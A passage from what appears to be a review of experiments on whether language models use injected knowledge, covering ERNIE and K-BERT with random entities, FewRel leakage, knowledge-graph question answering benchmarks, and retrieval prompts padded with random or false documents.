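ERNIE's fusion step makes entities easy to ignore, because it multiplies each entity's vector by the matrix $\tilde W_e$ before adding the result to the text's representation. If every number in $\tilde W_e$ is close to zero, matching facts, random facts and noise all give nearly the same output.

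Fine-tuning on random entities pushes the model in this direction. Random vectors contain no information about the right answer, so they only add errors, and training tends to reduce $\tilde W_e$ just as it reduces $v$ in the linear model. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, fine-tuning on Open Entity takes about 190 to 630 updates, which may not be enough to bring the matrix close to zero. But the model can also ignore the entities by attending less to the names when it computes the sentence vector.

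FewRel is the only dataset with published scores for ERNIE both with random entities and with none.

| Model | F1 on FewRel | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.89 | Zhang and colleagues |
| ERNIE, no entities in fine-tuning | 85.79 | Zhang and colleagues |
| ERNIE, pre-trained without the entity-prediction task | 85.62 | Zhang and colleagues |
| ERNIE, random entities | 85.62 | Fu and colleagues |
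| ERNIE, matching entities | 87.87 | Fu and colleagues |
| ERNIE, matching entities | 88.32 | Zhang and colleagues |

Random entities did no better than no entities. The difference was −0.17 ± 0.8 points, with the uncertainty estimated from the variation between Fu and colleagues' runs, so random entities could have added about 0.6 points at most. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the scores come from two laboratories. Even so, this comparison is the best available evidence against regularisation in ERNIE. Entities clearly could influence the answers, since matching ones raised the score by more than 2 points on this dataset.

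The table also casts some doubt on Zhang and colleagues' view that ERNIE's 0.9-point lead without entities comes from knowledge it learned in pre-training. ERNIE still beat BERT by 0.7 points when they left the entity-prediction task out of pre-training and supplied matching entities during fine-tuning. More pre-training on ordinary Wikipedia text could explain both leads. Zhang and colleagues report no spread for these scores, so differences this small may be partly due to chance.

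The Open Entity results lack a control in which ERNIE is fine-tuned with its entity input empty. If ERNIE scored about 75.3 in that control, its gain over BERT's 73.6 would come from something other than the entities. If it scored close to 73.6, the random entities would be helping.

K-BERT needs a different explanation, because without its triples it is just BERT, with the same weights and pre-training. With noise, it scored 1.3 points above BERT on medical records and about 1 point above on financial news. Either the inserted material helped in some way, or the set-ups differed, which is possible because Fu and colleagues copied BERT's scores from the original K-BERT paper. Fine-tuning plain BERT in their own code would show which.

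### Form without meaning

Knowledge can also help through its form. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough study of this. It examined systems like those Raman and colleagues tested, which answer multiple-choice questions with help from ConceptNet. The graph component of these systems is a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates a vector for each concept using the vectors of its neighbours.

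They first pruned three such networks with a method that removes weights during training as long as the model can do without them. It removed almost all the weights that process the initial concept vectors, which contain the network's information about what each concept is, and accuracy didn't fall in any of the three systems. The weights that encode the types of links and concepts were much harder to remove.

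Wang, Zhang and colleagues then built a far simpler replacement, the Graph Soft Counter. A small network assigns each link a number between 0 and 1, using only the link's relation and whether the concepts at its ends come from the question, the answer or elsewhere. Each concept $i$ has a single number $n_i$, initially zero. The counter then performs two rounds of addition,

$$s_{ij} \leftarrow s_{ij} + n_j, \qquad n_i \leftarrow \sum_j s_{ij}$$

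where $s_{ij}$ is the number for the link between concepts $i$ and $j$. A central node, connected to all the concepts in the question and answer, ends up with a weighted count of the links within two steps of it. The system adds this count to the language model's score for the candidate.

They also tried an even simpler version that counts how often each kind of link occurs and feeds the counts to a small network. All systems in the table use RoBERTa as the language model, and scores are percentages of correct answers.

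| Graph component | Trainable weights in it | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.69 | 64.80 |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.11 | 66.85 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.41 | 67.80 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.48 | 70.33 |
| Plain counts of links | not given | 74.13 | not tested |

Both counters did at least as well as the graph neural networks on CommonsenseQA. The scores for the other systems again come from an earlier paper, so some of the counters' lead may be due to tuning. The main result is that counting is enough to match the complex networks, so it doesn't depend on that lead.

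Counting a ConceptNet link between "child" and "classroom" gives the system correct information about which concepts belong together, so it doesn't follow that random facts would work as well. If such systems count links by relation, that would also explain why swapping relations removed the gain on CommonsenseQA in Raman and colleagues' experiment. Counting can't explain their OpenBookQA result, where the gain remained with almost no links left to count.

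A version of this explanation could account for K-BERT's results with random triples and noise. K-BERT inserts triples directly after the names it finds in its knowledge graph. If Fu and colleagues put random facts and noise in the same places, the insertions still marked those names, and K-BERT's task was to find names. The model could then have benefited from the positions of the insertions without using their content. Fu and colleagues write that they did no alignment for random knowledge, so it is unclear where they inserted it.

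The explanation is less plausible for ERNIE on entity typing and relation classification. For these tasks, Zhang and colleagues marked the relevant names with special tokens and gave BERT the same marked input, so the positions of ERNIE's entity vectors provided little information that BERT didn't also have.

### Telling the explanations apart

Overload is compatible with the other three explanations, because it concerns only the difference between matching and random facts. Regularisation and ignoring the input are harder to combine, since noise can't regularise a model that ignores it. Noise might still regularise a model early in fine-tuning, before the model learns to ignore the input. The explanation may also differ between models.

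An experimenter could tell the explanations apart by fine-tuning copies of one pre-trained model, each with a different kind of input in place of the knowledge. The table shows, for each input, whether each explanation predicts a higher score than fine-tuning with the knowledge input empty.

| Input during fine-tuning | Regularisation | Gain from elsewhere | Form without meaning (position of names) |
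|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector at every name | No | No | Yes |
| New random numbers at every name | Yes | No | Yes |
| New random numbers at randomly chosen words | Yes | No | No |

A further test would be to fine-tune the model with noise at every name, then evaluate it with the knowledge input empty. If the noise helps by regularising the model, the gain should remain, because regularisation works during training. Jain and colleagues' models kept their gain when they answered questions without noise. A model that had learned to use the noise as a marker for names should lose its gain.

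For ERNIE on Open Entity, this experiment would take little compute, because five runs per condition would be enough to detect a gain of 1.8 points. The experimenter could also test overload by training entity vectors on graphs of different sizes and checking whether matching entities beat random ones only when the graph is small.

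## When does matching knowledge do better than random knowledge?

Matching knowledge does better when the task requires it and the model can't get it from the text or from its own memory. FewRel, a relation dataset, is the only dataset where both 2023 studies found a clear advantage for matching knowledge, of 1.5 to 3.3 points. On a newer benchmark whose questions each require particular triples, those triples raised one model's accuracy from 21% to at least 97%.

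### The exception

Each FewRel example is a sentence with two marked entities, and the model must choose which of 80 relations holds between them. Zhang and colleagues rearranged the dataset to give 8,000 training sentences and 16,000 test sentences, with the same number for every relation. Both later studies used ERNIE.

| Knowledge given to ERNIE | F1 on FewRel | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entities | 87.87 | Fu and colleagues |
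| Random entities | 85.62 | Fu and colleagues |
| True facts | 88.41 | Cao and colleagues |
| Same-type swaps | 86.88 | Cao and colleagues |
| Different-type swaps | 85.15 | Cao and colleagues |

Matching knowledge beat random entities by 2.3 points, same-type swaps by 1.5 points and different-type swaps by 3.3 points. The 95% intervals are no wider than ± 0.7 points, so all three lie well above zero.

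In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, plain BERT scored 84.89. ERNIE did hardly better with different-type swaps, but with same-type swaps it kept more than half of its gain over BERT. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from each entity's type, for example that one is a person and the other a city. The remaining 1.5 points depend on having the right person and the right city. Fu and colleagues' result with random entities fits this pattern. Their score is close to the one for different-type swaps, and an entity drawn at random from a large graph usually has the wrong type.

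### How the answer gets into the vectors

FewRel's labels are Wikidata relations, and ERNIE's entity vectors come from running TransE on Wikidata. Rearranging TransE's rule for a true triple gives

$$\mathbf{o} - \mathbf{s} \approx \mathbf{r}$$

If a sentence mentions Beijing and China and the correct label is "capital", subtracting Beijing's vector from China's gives roughly the vector for "capital", regardless of the rest of the sentence. Fu and colleagues called their FewRel result "risky" for this reason, and Cao and colleagues described the problem as information leakage.

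Cao and colleagues measured the leak with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier that isn't given the sentence. For each test example, it finds the training pairs whose vectors are most similar to those of the example's two entities, and uses their labels to choose an answer.

| | True facts | Same-type swaps | Different-type swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, no text | 69.67 | 42.10 | 17.71 |
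| ERNIE | 88.41 | 86.88 | 85.15 |

Guessing among 80 relations would be right about 1% of the time. The score of 69.67 is close to the 69.35 that Zhang and colleagues reported for a small neural network that did read the sentences but had no pre-training.

The classifier still scored 42.10 after same-type swaps, presumably because the types of two entities rule out most relations. For example, the relation between a person and a city can't be "capital". Different-type swaps removed most of the type information too, but the score stayed above chance, perhaps because Cao and colleagues swapped only people, places and organisations, which left entities such as songs and films unchanged.

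The nearest-neighbour score could fall only if Cao and colleagues also used swapped vectors for the FewRel sentences. The drop in ERNIE's score may therefore come from the false facts it received during fine-tuning and testing, as well as in pre-training.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that they had removed the facts related to FewRel from the knowledge graph before pre-training, to keep the comparison with BERT fair. Neither of the later papers mentions this. If the removal was complete and the later researchers used the same vectors, TransE was never trained on the triple (Beijing, capital, China). But it could still have placed Beijing near other capitals and China near other countries, which would make the missing relation easy to infer. The nearest-neighbour test can't distinguish a relation inferred this way from one that TransE was trained on.

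### Is that cheating?

A major use of relation classification is to extract new facts from text and add them to a knowledge graph. For that purpose, relying on a leak is close to cheating, because a leak helps most with facts that the graph already contains. ERNIE's advantage might shrink on pairs of entities that the graph doesn't connect. One could check this by scoring FewRel separately for sentences whose fact is in the graph and sentences whose fact is not.

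The leak helps show whether a model can use injected knowledge at all. On FewRel, where the entity vectors contained useful information, ERNIE did better with matching vectors than with random ones. Its null result on Open Entity therefore can't be explained by a fusion step that is unable to pass on any information from the vectors.

ERNIE probably used only part of the available knowledge, though. BERT gets about 15% of FewRel wrong. Suppose the nearest-neighbour classifier were right on 70% of those sentences, as it is on the whole test set. A system that picked the right answer whenever either BERT or the classifier had it would then score about 95, which is 10.5 points above BERT, compared with ERNIE's gain of 3.5. The true maximum is probably lower, because relations that are hard to tell apart in text may also be hard to tell apart from the vectors.

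Leaks can also inflate the scores of systems that receive their knowledge as text. *Zero- and Few-Shots Knowledge Graph Triplet Extraction with Large Language Models* (2023) studies extracting triples from a sentence when the model also receives similar triples from a knowledge base. It reports that picking at random from the supplied triples was very competitive with the language model when there were few of them, but got worse as the list grew. The right triples were often already on the list.

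### Shorter and cleaner triples

To remedy the overload they suspected, Fu and colleagues tried a much smaller amount of cleaner knowledge. They combined each entity's name and type from Wikidata with a broader concept from WordNet, producing triples such as (Grumpy Cat, cat, animal). WordNet has about 117,000 concepts, while Wikidata has more than 80 million entities. They added these conceptual triples to the text the same way they had added triples in their overload test, then fine-tuned plain BERT on the result.

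| Dataset | BERT, no triples | Random triples | Matching triples | Advantage of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | 84.89 | 83.43 | 87.34 | 3.9 ± 0.6 |
| TACRED | 66.00 | 61.04 | 66.54 | 5.5 ± 9.2 |
| Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.09 | 75.47 | 0.4 ± 0.7 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the remedy overcomes the original problem. Only the FewRel result supports this, and it is weaker than the 3.9-point gap suggests. Random triples lowered BERT's score by 1.5 points, so more than a third of the gap is damage from the wrong triples. (The BERT scores again come from Zhang and colleagues.)

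The gap between matching and random knowledge is larger than ERNIE's 2.3 points on the same dataset, but only because random knowledge did more harm. The score with matching knowledge is lower, at 87.34 compared with ERNIE's 87.87. Fu and colleagues also changed both the knowledge and its format, since ERNIE receives vectors and BERT received text. To test whether cleaner knowledge helps, they would have to compare conceptual triples with ordinary Wikidata triples in the same format, and they don't report F1 scores for the latter.

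One strength of the FewRel result is that a conceptual triple gives an entity's type but not its relation to the other entity, so it doesn't contain the answer as directly as ERNIE's vectors may. BERT gained 2.5 points from having the types written out, and ERNIE gained 2.0 points when it had the right types but the wrong entities. Both results suggest that entity types are useful for this task, and they are also the kind of knowledge needed in the Dylan example.

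On TACRED, the five runs with random triples had a standard deviation of 8.84 points. Four runs at 65.0 and one failed run at 45.2 would give almost exactly the reported average and standard deviation. If that is what happened, matching triples beat random ones by about 1.5 points when the failed run is excluded. Matching triples beat the copied BERT score by only 0.5 points.

The Open Entity result is the most surprising, because the task is to name an entity's type and the triple nearly states it. Yet matching triples improved the score by at most about 1 point over random ones, and random triples still improved it by 1.5 points over BERT. Fu and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be too small. Or the sentence alone may usually be enough to tell which of the six broad types applies, so the triple adds little.

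They also tried the remedy on ChatGPT with 50 examples from TACRED, asking it whether two entities were related and how. It gave 44 correct answers with no triples, 44 with all the Wikidata triples and 46 with conceptual triples. They wrote that conceptual knowledge "may exert a discernible impact on ChatGPT", but a difference of two answers could easily be due to chance. Even if only two answers changed, both would change in the same direction half the time by chance. The trial also didn't include random triples, so it couldn't show whether it mattered that the triples matched the examples.

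### The same facts in different tasks

These results raise the question of how much outside knowledge the tasks require. Zhang and colleagues concluded that GLUE requires none, because ERNIE did no better on it than BERT. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) studied the question directly by keeping the facts the same and changing the task for six language models.

The researchers first looked for questions on which a model had a firm belief. They asked the model several times whether each of two documented answers was right, and kept the question if it consistently accepted one and rejected the other. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an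 implausible one to a dance party.

The tasks required the model to use the passage in different ways. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion weights. The first row gives F1, and the others give the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
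| Answer only from the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Answer only from memory | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

A contradiction did no harm when the model only had to copy a sentence. That task resembles the tests in which Cao and colleagues supplied a document containing the answer. When the model had to answer from memory, the same contradictions lowered its score by 28 to 51 points. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, showed the same pattern on the memory task, scoring 89.2 with an agreeing passage, 33.7 with a plausible contradiction and 71.8 with an implausible one.

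Adding an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right had opposite effects on the two tasks that required knowledge. It raised Qwen's score from 70.2 to 85.5 when the model was supposed to follow the passage, and lowered it from 25.7 to 4.1 when the model was supposed to ignore the passage. Sensitivity to supplied facts can therefore help or hurt a model, depending on the task.

The memory results are more reliable than the results for answering from the passage. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B with weaker and stronger instructions and concluded that the pattern stayed the same, but this was true only for the memory task. On the passage task, Mistral scored higher with plausible contradictions than with agreeing passages under all three wordings of the instructions (57.5 compared with 44.8 for the neutral wording). In the main experiment, it had scored lower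 with plausible contradictions (28.5 compared with 65.3). Sun and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

*Task Matters* also concerns facts the model already has beliefs about. Measuring how much the right facts can add requires questions that the model can't answer without them.

### Questions that need particular triples

Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, built a benchmark of such questions, called GTSQA. GPT-4.1 received small pieces of Wikidata and wrote questions, together with the triples needed to answer each one and a database query. Software then ran the query to check the answer. One question asks for the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild, and answering it takes three triples:

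- (Gregory the Illuminator, child, St. Vrtanes I)
- (St. Vrtanes I, child, St. Husik I)
- (St. Husik I, canonization status, saint)

The 1,622 test questions need three triples on average, and the researchers kept only questions that require every entity they mention.

Without any triples, GPT-4o-mini answered 20.9% of the test questions correctly. With the required triples in its prompt, it answered 96.6% of the candidate questions correctly twice in a row. The researchers then gave it the remaining questions in their original wording, and only 8 of the 1,630 candidates still failed. They removed those 8, so selection partly explains GPT-4o-mini's success on the final test set, but its effect was very small.

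Stronger models also struggled without triples. GPT-4.1 reached 34.0% and GPT-5-mini 31.4%. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may recall more of the facts.

The main results don't include a condition with random triples. But random triples would almost never contain the facts needed to answer a question, so they seem unlikely to raise GPT-4o-mini's score from 21% to anywhere near 97%.

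### How much room is there for knowledge to help?

Cattaneo and colleagues also tested two retrieval systems on Mintaka, an older set of questions written by people. The language model and retrieval methods stay the same, and only the questions change. RoG predicts chains of relations that lead from the entities in the question to the answer. SubgraphRAG, which *Simple Is Effective* (2024) introduced, scores all the triples in the neighbourhood of those entities and returns the highest-scoring ones. With both systems, GPT-5-mini answers using the retrieved triples. Scores are percentages of questions with at least one correct answer.

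| Triples given to GPT-5-mini | Mintaka | GTSQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 31.4 |
| From RoG | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| From SubgraphRAG | 86.1 | 78.2 |

RoG added less than 1 point to GPT-5-mini's score on Mintaka but 36 points on GTSQA. Someone who tested only on Mintaka might have concluded that the model makes no use of retrieved facts.

A simple formula shows why. Let $p$ be the share of questions that the model gets right without triples, $q$ the share of its errors that the triples correct, and $h$ the share of its right answers that they spoil. Then

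$$\text{gain} = (1-p)\,q - p\,h$$

On Mintaka, $p$ is 0.79, so the gain can't exceed 21 points, and even a small $h$ can cancel most of it. On GTSQA, $p$ is 0.31, so the gain can reach 69 points. These limits don't fully explain the difference, because SubgraphRAG achieved two thirds of the possible gain on GTSQA and only one third on Mintaka. GTSQA excludes questions that require counting or filtering, and its questions passed a test of whether the right triples were enough to answer them, so triples could fix a larger share of the errors.

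The same limit applies to the 2023 experiments wherever the sentence alone was enough for BERT to find the answer.

Older question sets have other problems too. Cattaneo and colleagues cite an estimate that only 30% to 60% of the questions in several widely used benchmarks are factually correct. True facts can lower the score on a question whose official answer is wrong. *Simple Is Effective* found that more than half of WebQSP's test questions, or variants of them, were in the training set of another benchmark, CWQ. RoG had trained on both datasets. When it was trained on each separately, its F1 on WebQSP fell from 70.3 to 66.5, so some of its earlier success evidently came from having seen the test questions.

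### Missing facts and irrelevant facts

GTSQA also provides evidence about whether too much knowledge overwhelms a model. SubgraphRAG returned about 200 triples per question. Only 1.3% of these were necessary, but they included 79% of all the necessary triples, and GPT-5-mini did better with SubgraphRAG's output than with any other system's. A system called GCR returned between six and seven triples, of which 27% were necessary, but it found only 41% of the necessary ones and reached 56.6%. Missing facts lowered GPT-5-mini's score more than irrelevant ones did. Smaller language models stopped benefiting from longer lists sooner, so overload may still be a problem for a model as small as BERT.

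A model could also answer correctly by choosing a prominent entity from the triples, without following the facts. Cattaneo and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving GPT-4o-mini the shortest paths in the graph from the entities in the question to the answer. These paths always contain the answer but often skip the facts that lead to it. Gregory the Illuminator is himself a saint, so the shortest path in his case is a single triple about him that leaves out his grandchild.

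For four-step questions, the shortest paths left out more than 72% of the necessary triples. GPT-4o-mini had answered such questions correctly when given the necessary triples, but its accuracy was much lower with the shortest paths, even though its prompt contained the answer. It therefore needed the connecting facts as well as the answer. But only 13% of the triples on those paths were necessary, so irrelevant facts may also have lowered its accuracy.

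The quality of the facts also mattered in training. Cattaneo and colleagues trained three retrieval systems on the shortest paths and, separately, on the necessary triples, with three runs each. Training on the necessary triples instead of the shortest paths raised final accuracy from 45.3% to 51.8% for the weakest system, from 64.2% to 67.5% for RoG and from 75.1% to 78.2% for SubgraphRAG. All three differences were statistically significant.

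### Random facts about the right entity

The size of the advantage also depends on what experimenters mean by "random". Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, added triples to the prompts of eleven models without fine-tuning them. Their "random knowledge" was a random selection of triples about the entities in the question. Fu and colleagues would have counted these triples as aligned.

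These triples raised the accuracy of the smallest model, a version of T5 with 0.8 billion weights, from 7.0% to 21.6%. The largest, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, improved only from 63.6% to 65.9%, probably because it could already answer more of the questions without them. Some of the gain must come from draws that happened to include a useful triple. One entity in the paper's examples has 60 triples, so ten picked at random would include any particular one a sixth of the time.

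Baek and colleagues then selected the triples whose wording was most similar to the question, and report that this beat other prompting methods by up to 48% on average. Comparing these two conditions measures the value of choosing the right fact about an entity, whereas Fu and colleagues' comparison measures the value of having the right entity. On a task that needs a specific fact, a model can have the right entity and still lack the answer.

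## Do models use the documents placed in their prompt?

Language models do use the documents in their prompt. A relevant document can raise accuracy by tens of percentage points, and a false one can lower it below what the model achieves with no document. Random documents usually change accuracy by only a few points when the prompt and scoring are sound.

Retrieval-augmented generation injects knowledge as ordinary text by adding passages found by a search system to the prompt. Any language model can already process this text, whereas ERNIE needed extra training before it could use an entity vector.

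In 2024, researchers reported that adding random passages to the prompt could also raise accuracy in this setting. A reproduction published in July 2026 traced most of the effect to the prompt's wording and a tight limit on answer length.

### Random documents that seemed to help

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, tested four models with 2.7 to 7 billion weights on questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, they put the gold document, a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer, in the prompt with up to 18 other passages from a collection of 21 million. Some were distracting documents, which ranked high in a search for the question but lacked the answer. Others were random documents from the whole collection.

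The researchers told the models to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to write "NO-RES" if no document contained one. They cut every response off after 15 tokens and counted it as correct if it included an accepted answer. To save memory, they compressed the models' weights to 4 bits each.

A single distracting document lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%. Random documents did much less harm. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the random documents came first and the gold document stood right before the question.

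| Random documents added | Llama 2 | MPT | Phi-2 | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 21.5 | 44.4 | 43.3 |
| 1 | 48.6 | 21.3 | 45.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 52.2 | 29.3 | 43.1 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 56.1 | 29.1 | 42.6 | 37.0 |
| 14 | 58.6 | too long | too long | too long |

Only MPT gained much from the random documents. Llama 2 lost 8 points when the first one was added and ended up 2 points ahead only with at least 12, while Falcon only got worse. The order of the documents also mattered. Llama 2 scored 34.7% when the gold document was at the start of the prompt, with 18 random ones between it and the question.

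The paper's best-known figure, a gain of "up to 35%", comes from a different experiment, in which Llama 2 received whatever a search system returned instead of the gold document. It answered 18.7% of the questions correctly with four retrieved passages and 25.3% with 15 random Wikipedia passages added, a gain of 6.6 points, or about 35% of the starting score. Adding Reddit posts (27.9%) or strings of random words (26.3%) instead of the Wikipedia passages worked slightly better.

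Llama 2's starting score in that experiment is suspiciously low. The four retrieved passages included an accepted answer for 48% of the questions, so the model failed on most of the questions whose answer was in its prompt. Anything that made it slightly better at producing a usable answer could have raised its score.

Regularisation can't explain these gains, because the noise was present only at test time. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that a model may sometimes concentrate its attention on too few tokens. They found that adding random documents tripled the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its attention, but they did not settle on an explanation.

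### The same experiment with a better prompt

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) first repeated the experiments with the original settings and got nearly the same results. For example, Llama 2's score rose from 56.5% to 58.7% with 14 random documents. They then switched to uncompressed weights, added four newer models and changed the other settings step by step.

Mazuryk and colleagues used each model's chat template, the special markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply. Chat models are meant to be prompted with these markers, but Cuconasu and colleagues had left them out. Mazuryk and colleagues also raised the response limit from 15 to 100 tokens and rewrote the instruction, dropping the five-token rule and the NO-RES option. Each cell shows accuracy with the gold document alone, then with 14 random documents added.

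| Settings | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 60.9 → 61.0 | 14.6 → 67.9 |
| With chat template | 9.1 → 22.9 | 67.5 → 35.2 |
| With chat template and 100 tokens | 54.7 → 68.9 | 77.7 → 80.8 |
| With chat template, 100 tokens and new instruction | 81.3 → 78.9 | 87.0 → 85.1 |

Random documents raised Llama 3's score by 53 points with the original prompt, but this gain doesn't show that the model became better at finding answers. With that prompt, 73.6% of its responses contained a placeholder, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", and 98.5% of those responses were wrong. Random documents raised the score by making such responses less common.

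The chat template fixed the placeholders, but the models now tended to begin with a phrase like "The answer can be found in Document", and the 15-token limit cut them off before they reached the answer. This happened in 46.0% of Llama 3's wrong responses with the gold document alone. With 14 random documents, it happened in 73.6%, and accuracy fell by almost half. The length limit could therefore make random documents look harmful as well as helpful.

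With the higher limit, Llama 2 still gained 14 points. When given only the gold document, which always contained the answer, it included NO-RES in 51.7% of its wrong responses. Some of these responses weren't really wrong. Asked whom the Yellow Rose of Texas is named after, the model wrote "Emily Morgan" and then NO-RES. The passage gives Emily Morgan as another name for Emily D. West, but the answer key lists only Emily D. West.

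With the new instruction, Llama 2's gain disappeared. All five models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5) scored between 81% and 87% with the gold document alone, and adding 14 random documents lowered their scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Some of the overall rise in accuracy may come from lenient scoring, because a longer response is more likely to quote a part of the passage that contains an accepted answer. That leniency applies with and without random documents, so it is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from adding them.

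Mazuryk and colleagues concluded that the original effect came from the prompt, the length limit and the scoring. Their results support this for the experiment with the gold document, though some small gains remain. With a second new instruction, which asked for a short answer and allowed "Unsure about answer", Qwen2.5 still gained 2.2 points, while Llama 2 lost 5.

The paper says the effect survives without compression, but its results show this only for MPT, whose score rose from 17.5% to 27.0% with eight random documents. Uncompressed Llama 2 fell from 60.9% to 53.6% with 14 random documents in one set of runs and stayed at about 61% in another. Llama 2's small original gain may therefore have depended on compression. The paper does not explain the 7-point difference between the two sets of runs.

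Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the experiment with retrieved passages, which gave the 35% figure, under the original settings but not with the improved prompt. This is the largest gap in their reproduction. The same instruction and length limit probably distorted that result too, but confirming this would require another run.

### Which kinds of noise do harm?

In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared more kinds of noise on their benchmark, NoiserBench. They turned questions from existing datasets into multiple-choice questions offering the right answer, two false answers and "Uncertain". The table gives two models' average accuracy on questions from seven datasets.

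| Material in the prompt | Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | Qwen2 (7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 51.6 | 43.0 |
| Right document only | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| Right document and false statements | 45.6 | 34.0 |
| Right document and related text without the answer | 85.4 | 83.7 |
| Right document and spelling errors | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| Right document and unrelated text | 88.7 | 86.6 |
| Right document and web links or code | 86.9 | 88.1 |
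| Right document and strings of random words | 89.9 | 88.1 |

False statements lowered scores by far the most. Both models scored lower when given the right document alongside a false one than when given no document.

Related text without the answer lowered scores by only 1 to 3 points, while one distracting document lowered Llama 2's score by 14 points in Cuconasu and colleagues' experiment. The multiple-choice format may account for much of the difference. A related passage contains many wrong names that a model could copy, but those names are rarely among the four options. Wu and colleagues wrote their false statements to support the false options, so a model could still choose the answers those statements supported.

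They call the last three kinds of noise in the table beneficial, though the gains are small, from 0.1 to 3.3 points. In a test of eight models on a single dataset, strings of random words produced a larger gain, raising average accuracy from 72.2% to 79.7%. Most of this gain comes from one model, the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven gained 2.4 points on average.

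This Llama 2 scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, even though the right document was in its prompt. That looks more like a failure to answer in the expected form, as with Llama 3's placeholders, than a failure to understand the document. Wu and colleagues propose that noise leads to more standard answer formats, but when they compared responses by hand, the format was better with noise in 26 of 100 cases and better without it in 23.

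### Adding random text and replacing the right text

The random-document experiments differ from the injection experiments in a way that changes what equal scores mean. In the notation $y = f(x, k)$, where $x$ is the question and $k$ the right knowledge, let $r$ be random material. Fu and colleagues compared

$$f(x, k) \quad\text{with}\quad f(x, r)$$

while Cuconasu, Mazuryk, Wu and their colleagues compared

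$$f(x, k) \quad\text{with}\quad f(x, k + r)$$

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the right facts were missing, so equal scores meant that having them had made no difference. In the other experiments, the right document was still in the prompt, so we would expect equal scores from a model that used that document and ignored the rest.

None of the three document studies reports results with random documents in place of the right one, so the closest comparison is between the right document and no document. In Cuconasu and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 scored 11.2% without a document and 56.4% with the right one. The strict prompt may have lowered the score without a document, but it can hardly explain a gap of 45 points. On NoiserBench, Llama 3 gained 35 points from the right document. By contrast, ERNIE's average scores on Open Entity with matching and random entities differed by 0.04 points.

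*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites evidence from Cheng and colleagues (2024) that random documents do worse than no documents. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of six models, adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, led the models to fail to use an answer they had learned in over 60% of cases. If this holds generally, replacing the right document with a random one would hurt performance more than removing it. Jeripity Venkata did not test irrelevant passages, so this claim rests on the earlier work alone.

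### Does instruction tuning weaken reliance on the prompt?

Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on instructions paired with good responses. It is one of the steps companies use to turn a base model, which has only been pre-trained, into a chat assistant. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* that it can make a model worse at finding information in its prompt. They hid one sentence in a long irrelevant text, asked the model about that sentence and checked how many of its key words appeared in the answer.

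Most of the eight instruction-tuned models tested did worse than their base versions when the prompt was in their chat template, but most of the loss disappeared without the template. Llama 2 with 13 billion weights found 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. In the worst case, the figures were 84.7% and 99.3%. The tuned models could therefore still find the sentence, but the template's markers for the user's text and the reply made them less reliable at it.

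The template also shifted attention away from the user's text and towards the reply. Wang, Bai and colleagues suspect that models learn to do this from training examples they can answer without using the supplied text. By their measure, only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular datasets depended strongly on what the user had provided. Fine-tuning could teach ERNIE to ignore its entities in a similar way, since in both cases the training data do little to reward using an input.

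One remedy is to mark the context-dependent examples with a special token during fine-tuning and add the same token to every test prompt. In the best case, this raised the share of key words that a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 found from 33.8% to 70.1%. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the gains were only 0.2 to 2.9 points across nine combinations of model and training data.

A model can find a sentence in its prompt without accepting what it states. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models accept false facts. One prompt the models had to complete was "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A longer version added a passage of invented evidence, such as that an NBA team had drafted Messi. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each model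 gave the false answer.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Longer passage, base | Longer passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion weights) | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion weights) | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

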